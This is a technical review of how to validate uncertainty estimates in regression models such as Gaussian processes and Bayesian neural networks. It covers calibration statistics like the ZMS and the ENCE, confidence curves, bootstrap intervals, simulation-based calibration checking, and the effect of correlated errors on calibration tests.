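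An observed value above the reference also fails the check. For a neural network whose uncertainties came from a molecule's distance to the training data, the rank correlation was 0.23 and the reference only 0.13, because the uncertainties covered too narrow a range. After Rasmussen and colleagues refitted the conversion from distance to uncertainty, the reference rose to 0.24, while the correlation stayed at 0.23 because rescaling doesn't change ranks.

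The reference also depends on the test set. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, one toy model has a simulated correlation of 0.27 on test inputs between −4 and 4, and 0.65 when the inputs extend to −6 and 6, beyond the training data. Differences in rank correlation between test sets therefore mostly reflect how widely the uncertainties vary.

The choice of D affects this reference only modestly. In Pernot's nine datasets, switching from a normal distribution to the Student-t with six degrees of freedom lowered the reference by 0.01 or 0.02.

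### Expected normalised calibration error

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) compares errors with uncertainties separately for small and large u. The user sorts the test points by u and divides them into N bins. In each bin, RMV is the square root of the average u², and RMSE is the square root of the average E². Then

ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets and recommended the ENCE. A perfectly calibrated model has an ENCE above zero, although they treat zero as the usual mark of perfect calibration. The RMSE of a finite bin never equals the RMV, and taking absolute values stops the positive and negative deviations from cancelling.

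The expected value follows from the scatter of the ZMS. In a bin of n points with similar u, the ratio RMSE/RMV is the square root of the bin's ZMS. Taking a square root roughly halves a small relative deviation, so the ratio has a standard deviation of about

½ × √((κ − 1)/n)

and its average absolute deviation from 1 is about 0.80 times that. (Statisticians call this kind of first-order approximation the delta method.) With 100 points per bin, a normal D gives 0.80 × 0.071 = 0.056. The Student-t gives 0.80 × 0.112 = 0.089.

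Pernot's simulations also give 0.056 for the normal, and 0.082 for the Student-t. The approximation is a little high for the Student-t because heavy tails skew the bin values, which makes the normal-distribution factor of 0.80 too large. For 2,040 test points in 20 bins, 95% of the simulated ENCE values lay between 0.038 and 0.076 under the normal, and between 0.055 and 0.114 under the Student-t. With the same data and uncertainties, a measured ENCE of 0.08 would therefore fail the check under the normal but fall well within the range for the Student-t.

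The reference value of the ENCE depends on the number of bins as much as on D. For a normal D, Pernot finds a reference of about 0.56 × √(N/M) for N bins and M test points. With 2,040 points, the reference rises from 0.039 for 10 bins to 0.088 for 50. Pernot had already shown the square-root growth in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023), and concluded that users should compare ENCE values only under identical binning. The comparison also requires test sets of equal size. With ten bins, a perfect model with normal errors has an ENCE of about 0.13 on 200 points and 0.025 on 5,000, so ranking datasets by ENCE partly ranks them by size.

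This is consistent with the evidence behind Wibbeke and colleagues' recommendation. In their decisive experiment, they started from calibrated predictions with normal errors, distorted the means and uncertainties, and counted how often each metric worsened by at least 3%. They needed no reference because the data, bins and error distribution stayed the same. The experiment supports using the ENCE to detect a change in calibration on one dataset, but it does not show that a given ENCE is low enough.

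A user can test the ENCE without D by computing it for many numbers of bins N, fitting a straight line against √N and extending the line to zero bins. A calibrated model's ENCE grows in proportion to √N, so the line should meet the axis at zero. In *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023), Pernot advises keeping at least 30 points in each bin and leaving out values of N below roughly 16 to 36, where the relation is not yet linear. The method therefore needs a large test set, since 1,000 points allow at most 33 bins and leave almost no values of N to fit.

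The version of the ENCE based on the ZMS averages the absolute logarithm of each bin's ZMS:

ZMSE = average over bins of |ln ZMS|

This statistic takes the logarithm of each bin's ZMS, so a bin with a ZMS of 2 gets the same weight as one with 0.5. It has the same dependence on the error distribution D. At 100 points per bin, Pernot's fitted formulas give a reference value of 0.114 under the normal distribution and 0.164 under the Student-t.

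### Confidence curves

A confidence curve shows the typical error of the remaining predictions as the user discards those with the largest uncertainties u. At each step, the user removes another 1% of the test set and recomputes the root-mean-square error or the mean absolute error of the rest. If the uncertainties are informative, the curve falls steadily.

Many people compare the confidence curve with an "oracle" curve, which discards the largest errors first. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, points out that this comparison assumes a very odd error distribution D, in which every error equals exactly +u or −u. The oracle also ignores the model's uncertainties, so it can't show whether they have the right size. Pernot replaced it with a reference curve simulated from the uncertainties.

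The error measure determines whether that curve depends on D. A calibrated model's expected squared error is u² under every D, so its root-mean-square error is the square root of the average u² among the remaining points. But its mean absolute error is 0.80u under the normal and 0.75u under the Student-t. For a test set split equally among predictions with u = 1, 2 and 3, the reference curves are as follows.

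| Points kept | Root-mean-square error, any D | Mean absolute error, normal | Mean absolute error, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.16 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| u = 1 and u = 2 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| u = 1 only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A validator who assumes a normal D and observes the last column would conclude that every u is about 6% too large. Dividing each curve by its starting value removes the difference, because 0.80 and 0.75 are constant factors. It also removes the information about calibration, since doubling every u would leave the normalised reference unchanged.

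Pernot confirmed this with five distribution shapes, from uniform to Student-t with four degrees of freedom. The references coincided for root-mean-square error but not for absolute error. Under either measure, heavier tails widened the confidence band around the reference, so a curve near the edge of the band is still ambiguous. Pernot considers this widening a secondary effect and recommends the root-mean-square version with a normal D as the default.

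Confidence curves also need no bins. In one set of Gaussian process predictions for the stability of perovskite crystals, the z-scores of the small uncertainties looked fine in 20 bins, but the confidence curve dropped abruptly to zero before its end. Using 30 bins revealed the cause, a cluster of points with uncertainties around 0.01 and errors below 0.00000001, which the 20 bins had averaged away.

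### Where the interval should come from

Comparing a statistic with its reference requires a measure of chance variation. Rasmussen and colleagues, and Pernot in 2022, used the scatter of the simulated values. Pernot's 2024 study of nine datasets instead puts an interval around the observed statistic by bootstrapping the test set. Each repetition draws as many test points as the set contains, with replacement, keeps each error paired with its u, and recomputes the statistic. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, after a correction for bias and skewness. The statistic passes if the simulated reference lies inside the interval. With about 10,000 simulations, the uncertainty of the reference is negligible.

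Pernot gives two reasons for the change. A simulated interval ignores the uncertainty of the observed statistic, so statistics with a known reference would get a different test from those without one. More seriously, the width of a simulated interval depends on D even where the reference doesn't. The largest of the nine datasets, with 13,885 molecules, has a ZMS of 0.97. Simulation with a normal D gives an interval of 0.98 to 1.02, which excludes that value, while simulation with the Student-t gives 0.96 to 1.04, which includes it. The bootstrapped interval is 0.94 to 1.01 and doesn't require a choice of D.

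The second reason no longer applies when the model prescribes D. The simulated interval is then the range of values implied by the model's own distribution, which is legitimate to test. Simulating from the joint predictive distribution also keeps the correlation between errors at neighbouring inputs, which the bootstrap loses because it treats test points as independent. Users of these models therefore have reason to compute both intervals. If the bootstrapped interval contains the reference but the simulated interval excludes the observed value, the problem is probably the shape of D or the correlations, rather than the size of u.

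### Pernot's workflow and its results

Pernot's procedure for validating any statistic is this:

1. Confirm that the statistic suits the data, since very heavy tails in the errors or the uncertainties can make it unreliable.
2. If it has a known reference, as the ZMS does, check whether the bootstrapped interval contains it.
3. If it has no known reference but there are good grounds for a particular D, simulate the reference from that D and apply the same check.
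4. If D is unknown, simulate two references, one with a normal D and one with a unit-variance Student-t with six degrees of freedom. If they differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, drop the statistic. Otherwise carry on as in step 3.

Six degrees of freedom is a compromise. Fewer degrees of freedom would produce so many outliers that the statistics become erratic, and with four or fewer the kurtosis is not finite. More would make the alternative distribution too similar to the normal.

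Pernot applied both references to nine published datasets of physical and chemical properties, with these results for the bootstrapped interval and, for the binned statistics, 20 bins:

| Statistic | Reference, normal | Reference, Student-t | Datasets passing, normal | Datasets passing, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Rank correlation | 0.11 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.55 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
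| ENCE | 0.026 to 0.058 | 0.038 to 0.083 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| ZMSE | 0.043 to 0.112 | 0.066 to 0.164 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Only the ZMS remains after step 4. The dataset that passes on the ENCE and the ZMSE under the Student-t has z-scores close to normal, so the normal reference is more plausible and the pass is probably false. Pernot also rejected all nine datasets, including this one, by extrapolating the ZMSE to zero bins. Pernot notes that for two of the nine, one could choose a number of bins at which the ZMSE agrees with the Student-t reference, which shows how easily a free choice of D can produce a pass.

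For rank correlation, the rule in step 4 looks stricter than it needs to be, since all nine verdicts were the same under both references. In the first dataset the references were 0.40 and 0.38, each with a standard error of about 0.0002. They differ by a hundred standard errors, but the bootstrapped interval ran from 0.467 to 0.536, so the choice of reference could not have changed the verdict. The standard error also shrinks as simulations are added, and with enough computing time the rule would disqualify a statistic for any dependence on D, however slight. It would be more useful to compare the gap between the references with the width of the bootstrapped interval. By that measure the ENCE fails and rank correlation often passes, although Pernot concludes that for an unknown D one can only check that the correlation is positive.

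Four datasets passed on the ZMS, and two different ones passed on rank correlation. The ZMS depends on the overall size of the uncertainties, while rank correlation depends on their order and relative spread, so neither can replace the other. For models with an unknown error distribution D, Pernot recommends confidence curves based on the root-mean-square error, with a bootstrapped interval, as a more powerful alternative to rank correlation.

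With a Gaussian process or a Bayesian neural network, the user goes to step 3, and the ENCE and rank correlation become usable again. For a Gaussian process with normal noise, the normal columns of the table apply. For a Bayesian neural network, the errors come from the stored predictive samples, so the table's columns may not apply. Step 3 still requires a reason to believe that D is correct, and the z-scores were far from normal for most of the nine datasets, including two from Gaussian process ensembles.

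### Why classification needs no such assumption

A classifier predicts a probability for each possible label, and it is calibrated if, for example, labels given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. The standard measure, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by the probability of the predicted label, compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the absolute gaps.

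Like the ENCE, the expected calibration error (ECE) is positive on average even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, the share that is correct has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the average absolute gap between that share and 80% is about 0.032. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes this bias to measuring the gap on the same data used to compute the group averages, which lets noise in those averages inflate the gap. In simulations with known calibration, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) found that the bias on small datasets was larger for better-calibrated models.

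Calculating the 0.032 did not require assuming an error distribution. A prediction is either correct or not, so a probability of 80% determines the whole distribution of the outcome, including its variance of 0.8 × 0.2. With many labels, the list of predicted probabilities is also the whole distribution.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to build a test. The test resamples the predictions, draws a new label for each from its predicted probabilities, and recomputes the calibration error. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the error for a perfectly calibrated classifier, and the p-value is the share of simulated errors at or above the observed one. The method, known as consistency resampling, goes back to Bröcker and Smith's 2007 work on weather forecasts. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based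 epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) notes that it works with any estimator of calibration error.

A test based on the p-value may reject the classifier with the smaller estimated calibration error and accept the one with the larger. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an extreme case in which two calibrated classifiers have different estimated errors. It has two equally common labels, one data point and one group. A classifier that always gives the right label with certainty has an estimated error of 0, and one that always gives each label a probability of 50% has an estimated error of 0.5.

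In regression, the equivalent of drawing a label is drawing an observation, which requires more than a mean and a u. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) builds its consistency bands from resampled observations in much the same way, but treats how to generate them as the "critical question". A full predictive distribution answers that question, because the user of a Gaussian process or a Bayesian neural network can draw new observations from the model's own predictions, just as Vaicenavicius and colleagues draw labels.

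## Why a correct model can still show non-normal errors on one test set

If a Gaussian process with normal noise is correct, each z-score has a standard normal distribution. The z-scores from one test set would look like draws from that distribution if the errors were independent, but errors usually aren't. A correct model can therefore produce a lumpy or lopsided set of z-scores on the one function it has to predict.

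### Many functions at one input, one function at many inputs

The z-scores can be arranged in a table with a column for every input and a row for every function still possible after training, with more probable functions taking up more rows. Only the function varies within a column. If the hyperparameters are fixed in advance, the z-scores in every column follow the standard normal distribution exactly. Pion and Vazquez call the z-score a pivot because its distribution doesn't depend on the kernel, the training data or the input.

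A test set comes from one fixed function, so without measurement noise the z-score at each input is a fixed number, and the only randomness is in which inputs end up in the test set. Pion and Vazquez point out that the distribution of z-scores across inputs for one function is generally not normal, especially in its tails.

In the extreme case, the errors at all inputs are perfectly correlated. Each row then repeats one number, so the histogram of any one test set is a single spike, even though every column is exactly normal.

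For a milder case, suppose that 1,000 test points fall into 11 clusters of about 91 neighbours. Errors within a cluster are nearly equal, and errors in different clusters are independent, so the histogram has 11 spikes. With probability 0.95¹¹, or 57%, all 11 values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, and the 95% intervals cover every observation. Otherwise at least one whole cluster falls outside, and coverage is 91% or less. Coverage averaged over functions is exactly 95%, but no single test set shows that figure. A validator who assumed that all 1,000 errors were independent would put the standard error of the coverage at 0.7 percentage points and would reject the model at 91% coverage, which is almost six standard errors below 95%.

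Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, trained an emulator on 20 runs of a toy simulation with two inputs. An emulator is a fast statistical approximation of a slow computer simulation. They then simulated from the emulator's own joint distribution to see what coverage to expect on 25 test runs. The 95% intervals had a mean coverage of 95.1%, but the median was 100% and the standard deviation was 7.2 percentage points. Independent errors would have given a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

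When the test inputs cover a region much wider than the distance over which errors are correlated, the test set contains many nearly independent groups of errors, and the histogram of its errors approaches a normal distribution. Measurement noise also brings the histogram closer to normal because it weakens the correlations.

Pion and Vazquez illustrate the mismatch with the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test function with two inputs. They trained a Gaussian process on 40 points, and the z-scores at 1,000 test points were not normally distributed. But this function is a fixed formula, not a draw from the Gaussian process, so an unsuitable kernel could also be responsible, and the histogram of z-scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

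### Calibration relative to the inputs

Pion and Vazquez therefore define calibration for a fixed function and fixed training data, with the new input drawn from a distribution μ, such as the uniform distribution over the region of interest. A model has correct μ-coverage at the 95% level if its intervals contain the function value over 95% of the input region, as weighted by μ. A stricter condition, μ-probabilistic calibration, requires the PIT value at the new input to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

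They made this choice because it can be tested. A normal distribution gives some probability to every range of values, so one function value at one input can never strictly refute it. But a validator can use a fresh test set to estimate the share of inputs where the interval contains the function, and reject the claimed share if it is wrong.

But a model can be calibrated in this sense and still make absurd predictions. In an example from Pion and Vazquez, the true function equals c for all inputs between 0 and 1, and μ is uniform. At input x, the model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean c + Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ⁻¹(x) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability x.

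| Input x | Predicted mean | z-score | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | c − 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.975 |
| 0.25 | c − 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | c | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | c + 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.975 | c + 1.96 | −1.96 | 0.025 |

The PIT value is always 1 − x, so it is exactly uniform when x is. The z-scores are then standard normal, the ZMS is 1, and every interval has the right coverage. Yet the predicted mean ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity for a constant function.

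A plot of the errors against x would show this model's flaw, since the errors are all positive below 0.5 and all negative above it. Pion and Vazquez recommend also scoring sharpness, or restricting the kinds of predictive distribution the model may use.

Calibration along a row and calibration down a column are therefore separate properties. A model with the correct distribution over functions can fail a calibration check on the inputs of one function. Conversely, the model in the table passes every check that averages over inputs, even though it is wrong about the function.

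### What Bayes' rule guarantees

The guarantee for columns is that if we repeatedly draw a function from the prior, simulate training data from it, compute the posterior, and build a 95% interval for the function's value at some input, the interval will contain the true value exactly 95% of the time in the long run. This holds for small training sets, for any kernel and for neural networks, provided the posterior is computed exactly.

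A correct model is calibrated because, given the data, the true function has the same distribution as a draw from the posterior. When ranked with 99 posterior draws of the same quantity, the true value is equally likely to take any position from lowest to highest. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the manual of the statistics package Stan, explains that a 90% interval must therefore contain the true value with probability 90%.

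*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states that Bayesian inference is calibrated when averaged over the prior but not for any single parameter value. For example, suppose that a quantity θ has a standard normal prior, and that we observe it once with normal noise of variance 1, getting the value y. The posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so the 95% interval is y/2 ± 1.39. This interval contains θ 99.4% of the time if θ is 0, 96% if θ is 1, 78% if θ is 2, and only 41% if θ is 3. Averaged over the prior, which makes values like 3 rare, the coverage is exactly 95%.

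Validating a regression model involves one function, which is like having one θ. If the function is typical of the prior, coverage tends to be too high, and if it is unusual, coverage can be far too low. The function may also not belong to the prior, in which case the averaging is over functions that nobody needs to predict. For example, Al-Taweel (2018), in *Diagnostics and Simulation-Based Methods for Validating Gaussian Process Emulators*, notes that a computer simulation is not a random sample from a Gaussian process.

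### Dawid's theorem and the need for feedback

A well-known theorem removes the average over functions, but it requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, which an ordinary test set does not allow. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and is coherent, meaning that all the probabilities come from one joint distribution. Suppose infinitely many days are selected, each using only information available before that day's outcome. Dawid proves that the difference between the share of selected days with rain and the average forecast probability on those days tends to zero, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution. The same is true of intervals, so 75% intervals for the temperature will contain it on 75% of days in the long run.

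This result applies to a single sequence of outcomes, so one function is enough. The regression equivalent is to predict the test points one at a time, adding each point's observed value to the training data before predicting the next. If the model is correct, the resulting z-scores are independent standard normal draws.

A model gets no feedback between predictions on an ordinary test set, because it makes them all from the same training data. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on exchangeable events (events whose order carries no information) if and only if the forecaster regards them as independent. A Gaussian process does not treat test errors as independent, so its own probabilities imply that it will often look miscalibrated on a single test set.

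The theorem also doesn't show whether the forecaster's distribution is any good. Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, describes a coherent person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Dawid shows that forecasts are calibrated in reality if the model includes the process that generates the data, the prior doesn't rule that process out, and enough data would reveal its parameters.

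Outside that case, calibration is not guaranteed. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecasting rule, one can construct a process that makes it miscalibrated, for example by making rain fall 30% of the time whenever the forecast is 70%. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens this result by proving that, in a topological sense, most data sequences a forecaster could meet lead to miscalibration. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, found that calibration can also fail in a newer method that replaces the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting the next observation. If the rule misses relevant features of the data, the coverage of the method's intervals can be arbitrarily close to zero.

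Dawid regarded the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence, because it requires coherent forecasters to give probability zero to their own long-run miscalibration, however bad their record. He concluded that people should treat their own probabilities like a statistical system, and modify or discard them when they conflict with reality. This raises no philosophical difficulty for users of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, because nobody assumed that the model was infallible.

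### Simulation-based calibration checks the computation

The guarantee for columns is useful for finding errors in software. If exact Bayesian inference must be calibrated over the prior, then an inference program that isn't calibrated over the prior has a fault. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn this into a procedure:

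1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from them.
3. Run the inference program on that dataset and take L draws from the posterior it returns.
4. For a quantity of interest, count how many of the L draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank.

After many repetitions, the ranks should be uniform between 0 and L. As with PIT values, a U-shaped histogram means that the computed posteriors are too narrow on average, and a hump means that they are too wide. A lopsided histogram indicates bias. Spikes at both ends can mean that successive posterior draws are too similar, as often happens with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulated datasets for each bar of the histogram.

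Testing a program on a single known truth is much less informative, because a correct program will sometimes miss the truth, and one with a bug that makes its posteriors far too wide will nearly always include it.

The quantity in step 4 can be any single number that depends on the parameters. For a Bayesian neural network, the output at a chosen input is a natural choice, because swapping two hidden units changes the individual weights but not the function. The check is most useful for these networks, since their posteriors are approximations. For a Gaussian process with normal noise and fixed hyperparameters, the formula is exact, so only a programming mistake could make the check fail. If each simulation instead draws a new length-scale and the program makes a plug-in prediction, treating its estimate of the length-scale as exact, the histogram would tend to be U-shaped.

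Talts and colleagues write that the check concerns only "the computational aspect of our analysis", so passing it is no evidence that the model fits the world. If a Gaussian process has its length-scale fixed at 1, the simulated functions also have a length-scale of 1, and the ranks are uniform. If the real function varies ten times as fast, the intervals will still be badly wrong. Partly to prevent this misreading, *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) added the word "checking" to the method's name, since the method measures departures from calibration but doesn't produce calibration.

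The prior can also cover a wide range of datasets, and an inference program may work for most of them but not for the observed one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of simulation-based calibration that checks the inference conditional on the observed data. Both versions require fitting the model many times, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

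### How correlation inflates the scatter of the ZMS

The effect of correlated errors on a calibration statistic is easiest to calculate for the ZMS. Correlations change the variance of the ZMS but not its expected value, which stays at 1 because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on correlations.

For two jointly normal z-scores with correlation ρ, the covariance of their squares is 2ρ². The variance of an average of M terms is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by M². Here there are M variances, each equal to 2, and M(M − 1) covariances. Let r be the mean squared correlation over all pairs of test points. Then the covariances average 2r, and

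variance of ZMS = (2/M) × (1 + (M − 1) r)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is 2/M. Because r is an average of squared correlations, negative correlations raise it as much as positive ones of the same size.

*Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (Ginsbourger and Schärer, 2021) gives a formula for leave-one-out errors, which come from predicting each training point from all the others. In its example with ten evenly spaced points, the errors at the first two points have a correlation below −0.5.

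An r of 0.09 could mean that every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3. The 11 clusters described above also give an r of 0.09, since about 9% of the pairs are in the same cluster and almost perfectly correlated. The table shows the standard deviation of the ZMS for both cases.

| Test points M | Independent errors | r = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.43 |
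| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.42 |

With r = 0.09, 1,000 test points are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. Adding more test points from the same region barely reduces the standard deviation, which can't fall below √(2r) = 0.42.

Suppose a validator finds a ZMS of 1.3 on 1,000 test points. If the errors were independent, this would be 6.7 standard deviations above 1, and the model would clearly be wrong. With r = 0.09, it is only 0.7 above. A correct model would have a ZMS of 1.3 or more about 22% of the time with the 11 clusters, and about 16% of the time if every pair had a correlation of 0.3. So a ZMS of 1.3 may be no evidence against the model.

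A ZMS close to 1 is also weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Bastos and O'Hagan's toy emulator had a ZMS of 0.98 on its 25 test runs, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. But when Bastos and O'Hagan accounted for correlations between the errors, the same errors were far outside the range that the emulator predicted. *Quantifying Correlated Truncation Errors in Effective Field Theory* (2019) points out that adding up squared residuals treats the errors at different inputs as completely uncorrelated.

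Graphs can mislead in the same way. Ginsbourger and Schärer added ten points, packed into one fifth of the input range, to their ten evenly spaced ones. The model then looked inadequate on a quantile plot, which compares the sorted z-scores with those expected from a normal distribution. After they removed the correlations, a step described in the next section, the model's assumptions no longer looked unreasonable.

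To calculate r, the validator needs the covariances between predictions as well as each prediction's u. *Comparison of Gaussian process modeling software* (2017) found that most packages did not supply them. The covariances also come from the model under test, so errors in the model can distort r. If the fitted length-scale is too long, the model overstates the correlations between distant errors, which makes r too large and a bad ZMS seem acceptable. Such estimates can change with more data. When Bastos and O'Hagan refitted their toy emulator with more data, the estimated correlation length for the first input fell from 0.24 to 0.18. A large r therefore shows that the ZMS is a weak test of this model, and it shouldn't be treated as evidence that the model is correct.

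### What a bootstrap interval measures

The standard bootstrap resamples test points as if they were independent. For 1,000 roughly normal z-scores with a ZMS of 1.3, it gives a 95% interval of about 1.19 to 1.41, which excludes 1. With r = 0.09, such intervals would exclude 1 for a correct model more than 80% of the time, so they are much too narrow for testing the model.

If the test inputs are random draws from μ, the z-scores of one fixed function are independent draws from the distribution along its row. The bootstrap interval then describes the ZMS that this function would have over all inputs, and its width is about right. However, 1 is the wrong reference value for this interval, because a correct model implies a ZMS of 1 only on average over functions.

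Someone who will keep predicting the same function at inputs like those in the test set may care more about the ZMS for that function than about whether the model is correct. A ZMS of 1.3 means that the root-mean-square z-score is 1.14, so errors on this function are typically 14% larger than the stated uncertainties. That is worth correcting even if the model is correct.

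## Testing the predicted error distribution on held-out data

A validator should test the error distribution for bias first, then scale, then shape, and then repeat these checks within groups of predictions, because an early problem distorts every later check. For example, a bias raises the ZMS, and a wrong u makes the PIT histogram non-uniform even if D has the right shape. A Gaussian process also allows a test that uses the joint distribution of all the errors.

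### Choosing the data

The held-out inputs should resemble those the model will be used on. Graziani and Ngom point out that a validated interval carries no guarantee beyond the kind of data used to validate it. Test points that lie far apart check the model's long-range behaviour and may leave its short-range behaviour unchecked. Bastos and O'Hagan advise covering the whole region of use, since an emulator can pass everywhere else and still be wrong in an unsampled part. *Inference of the low-energy constants in Δ-full chiral effective field theory* (2023), which applies their diagnostics to a model of nuclear forces, warns against trusting the results blindly, since they depend on the chosen training and validation data.

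Test points drawn at random from the distribution the model will be used on are best for estimating coverage, but they may include few pairs of close neighbours, which are the most sensitive test of a kernel's length-scale. A large test set can include both random draws and close pairs. *Procedure*, a guide in the documentation of the emulator package mogp-emulator, recommends designing the validation points after fitting the model. Setting aside part of the training set works less well, because training points are usually spread out evenly and a subset of them is seldom a good test. Data used to repair a model can no longer test it, so each rebuilt model needs new test points.

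### Why training data and leave-one-out errors mislead

A prediction at a training point already uses the observation it is tested against. Take a Gaussian process with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.25 and a single observation y. At that input, the predicted mean is 0.8y, so the error is 0.2y, and the predicted variance u² is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. Over datasets drawn from this model, y² averages 1.25, so the average squared error is 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05 and the expected ZMS is 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11. The model is correct, but its uncertainties look three times too large. Its PIT values also cluster around 0.5, an effect that *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) explains for Bayesian models in general. Because this effect makes uncertainties look too large, an overconfident model can look calibrated on its training data.

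Leave-one-out validation predicts each point from all the others, which removes this problem but makes the errors depend on one another, because each observation is used to predict all the rest. In the simplest case, the model predicts every value by the average of the other values. With n observations, the leave-one-out error of point i is then n/(n − 1) times its deviation from the overall average. These deviations always sum to zero, so the errors do too, and a bias check on them will pass whatever the data are.

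Leave-one-out PIT values are dependent, which makes tests that assume independence far too lenient. Tesso and Vehtari simulated 5,000 datasets in each of six settings, with 50 groups of observations scattered around a smooth curve, and fitted a model that could reproduce the true process. They tested the leave-one-out PIT values for uniformity with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which should reject a correct model 5% of the time at the usual level but did so at most 0.2% of the time. A test that rejects correct models this rarely will also miss many wrong ones. The dependence grows with the model's effective number of parameters relative to the number of observations, so it matters most for flexible models on small datasets, where people are most tempted to skip a separate test set.

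Tesso and Vehtari propose a test that converts each PIT value into its own p-value and combines them with a formula that tolerates dependence. The test rejected the correct model between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time. In further simulations it was much better than its competitors at detecting heavy-tailed data, but it had no power against errors with lighter tails than the model's. Another solution is to simulate the reference distribution, as *LOO-PIT* (2024) does to look for contamination in measurements of galaxy clustering. The leave-one-out values there are highly correlated, and the baseline comes from simulated data without contaminants. Pion and Vazquez prefer an independent test set for judging a Gaussian process, which is the better choice wherever it is feasible.

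### Bias, then scale

The mean of the z-scores measures bias in units of u. With M independent errors and a correct u, its standard error is 1/√M. Pernot divides the mean by the standard deviation of the z-scores and reports the result as a percentage, which was 3% or less for seven of the nine published datasets. With large test sets, the size of a bias matters more than whether it is statistically detectable. For a set of 5,000 predictions, the bias was 5%. This is 3.6 standard errors from zero, so the bias is almost certainly real, but it adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the ZMS and hardly affects any interval.

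Biases of opposite sign can cancel and leave the mean z-score near zero, so the validator should also plot the z-scores against the predicted value and each input. Bastos and O'Hagan interpret a run of errors with the same sign in one region as a fault in the mean function, which is the Gaussian process's trend before conditioning on data.

The next step is to compute the ZMS, with an interval that allows for correlated errors. If the ZMS clearly differs from its expected value, the model's stated distribution has already failed, but the shape of D may still be right. Subtracting the mean from the z-scores and dividing by their standard deviation makes it possible to check the shape separately.

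### Shape

The z-scores of a Gaussian process with normal noise can go into one plot. Those of a Bayesian neural network may follow a different distribution at each input, so its user should pool PIT values instead. For a network with normal noise, the PIT value of an observation y is

PIT = average over the draws of Φ((y − μₛ) / σₛ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the PIT value gives a normal score, which should be standard normal at every input. Gneiting and colleagues mention this second transformation as a help in testing independence. Here it lets the user of a network draw the same plots as the user of a Gaussian process. Suppose a network predicts an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), which has u = 2.24, and the error is exactly 3u. The PIT value is 0.994 and the normal score is 2.49, so the observation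 is less surprising than its z-score of 3 would be under a normal distribution.

A quantile plot shows the sorted z-scores or normal scores against the values expected from a standard normal sample of the same size. If the model is right, the points lie near the diagonal. Bastos and O'Hagan read a slope above 1 as a sign that u is too small, a slope below 1 as a sign that it is too large, and curvature as a sign of non-normality. A few stray points at the ends suggest a local problem. Heavy tails bend both ends away from the diagonal. For example, a unit-variance Student-t with six degrees of freedom has longer tails and a narrower middle than the normal. Its top 0.5% of errors lie above 3.03, compared with 2.58 for the normal, and its top 25% lie above 0.59, compared with 0.67.

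The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest absolute difference between p and the share of PIT values below p, over all p from 0 to 1. Pion and Vazquez prove that the average coverage error over all levels is at most twice this distance. If the distance is 0.02, the coverage of the central intervals is therefore off by at most four percentage points on average. But the distance is not very sensitive to unusual tails, because the share of PIT values below p has to equal p at 0 and 1 whatever the tails look like.

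Fitting a Student-t distribution to the z-scores measures the tails more directly. Pernot does this by maximum likelihood and lets the distribution shift and rescale, which is important. For the dataset with a bias of 27%, the fit gave 3.1 degrees of freedom, meaning very heavy tails. An earlier fit to the squared z-scores ignored the bias and gave 20.2, which is close to normal.

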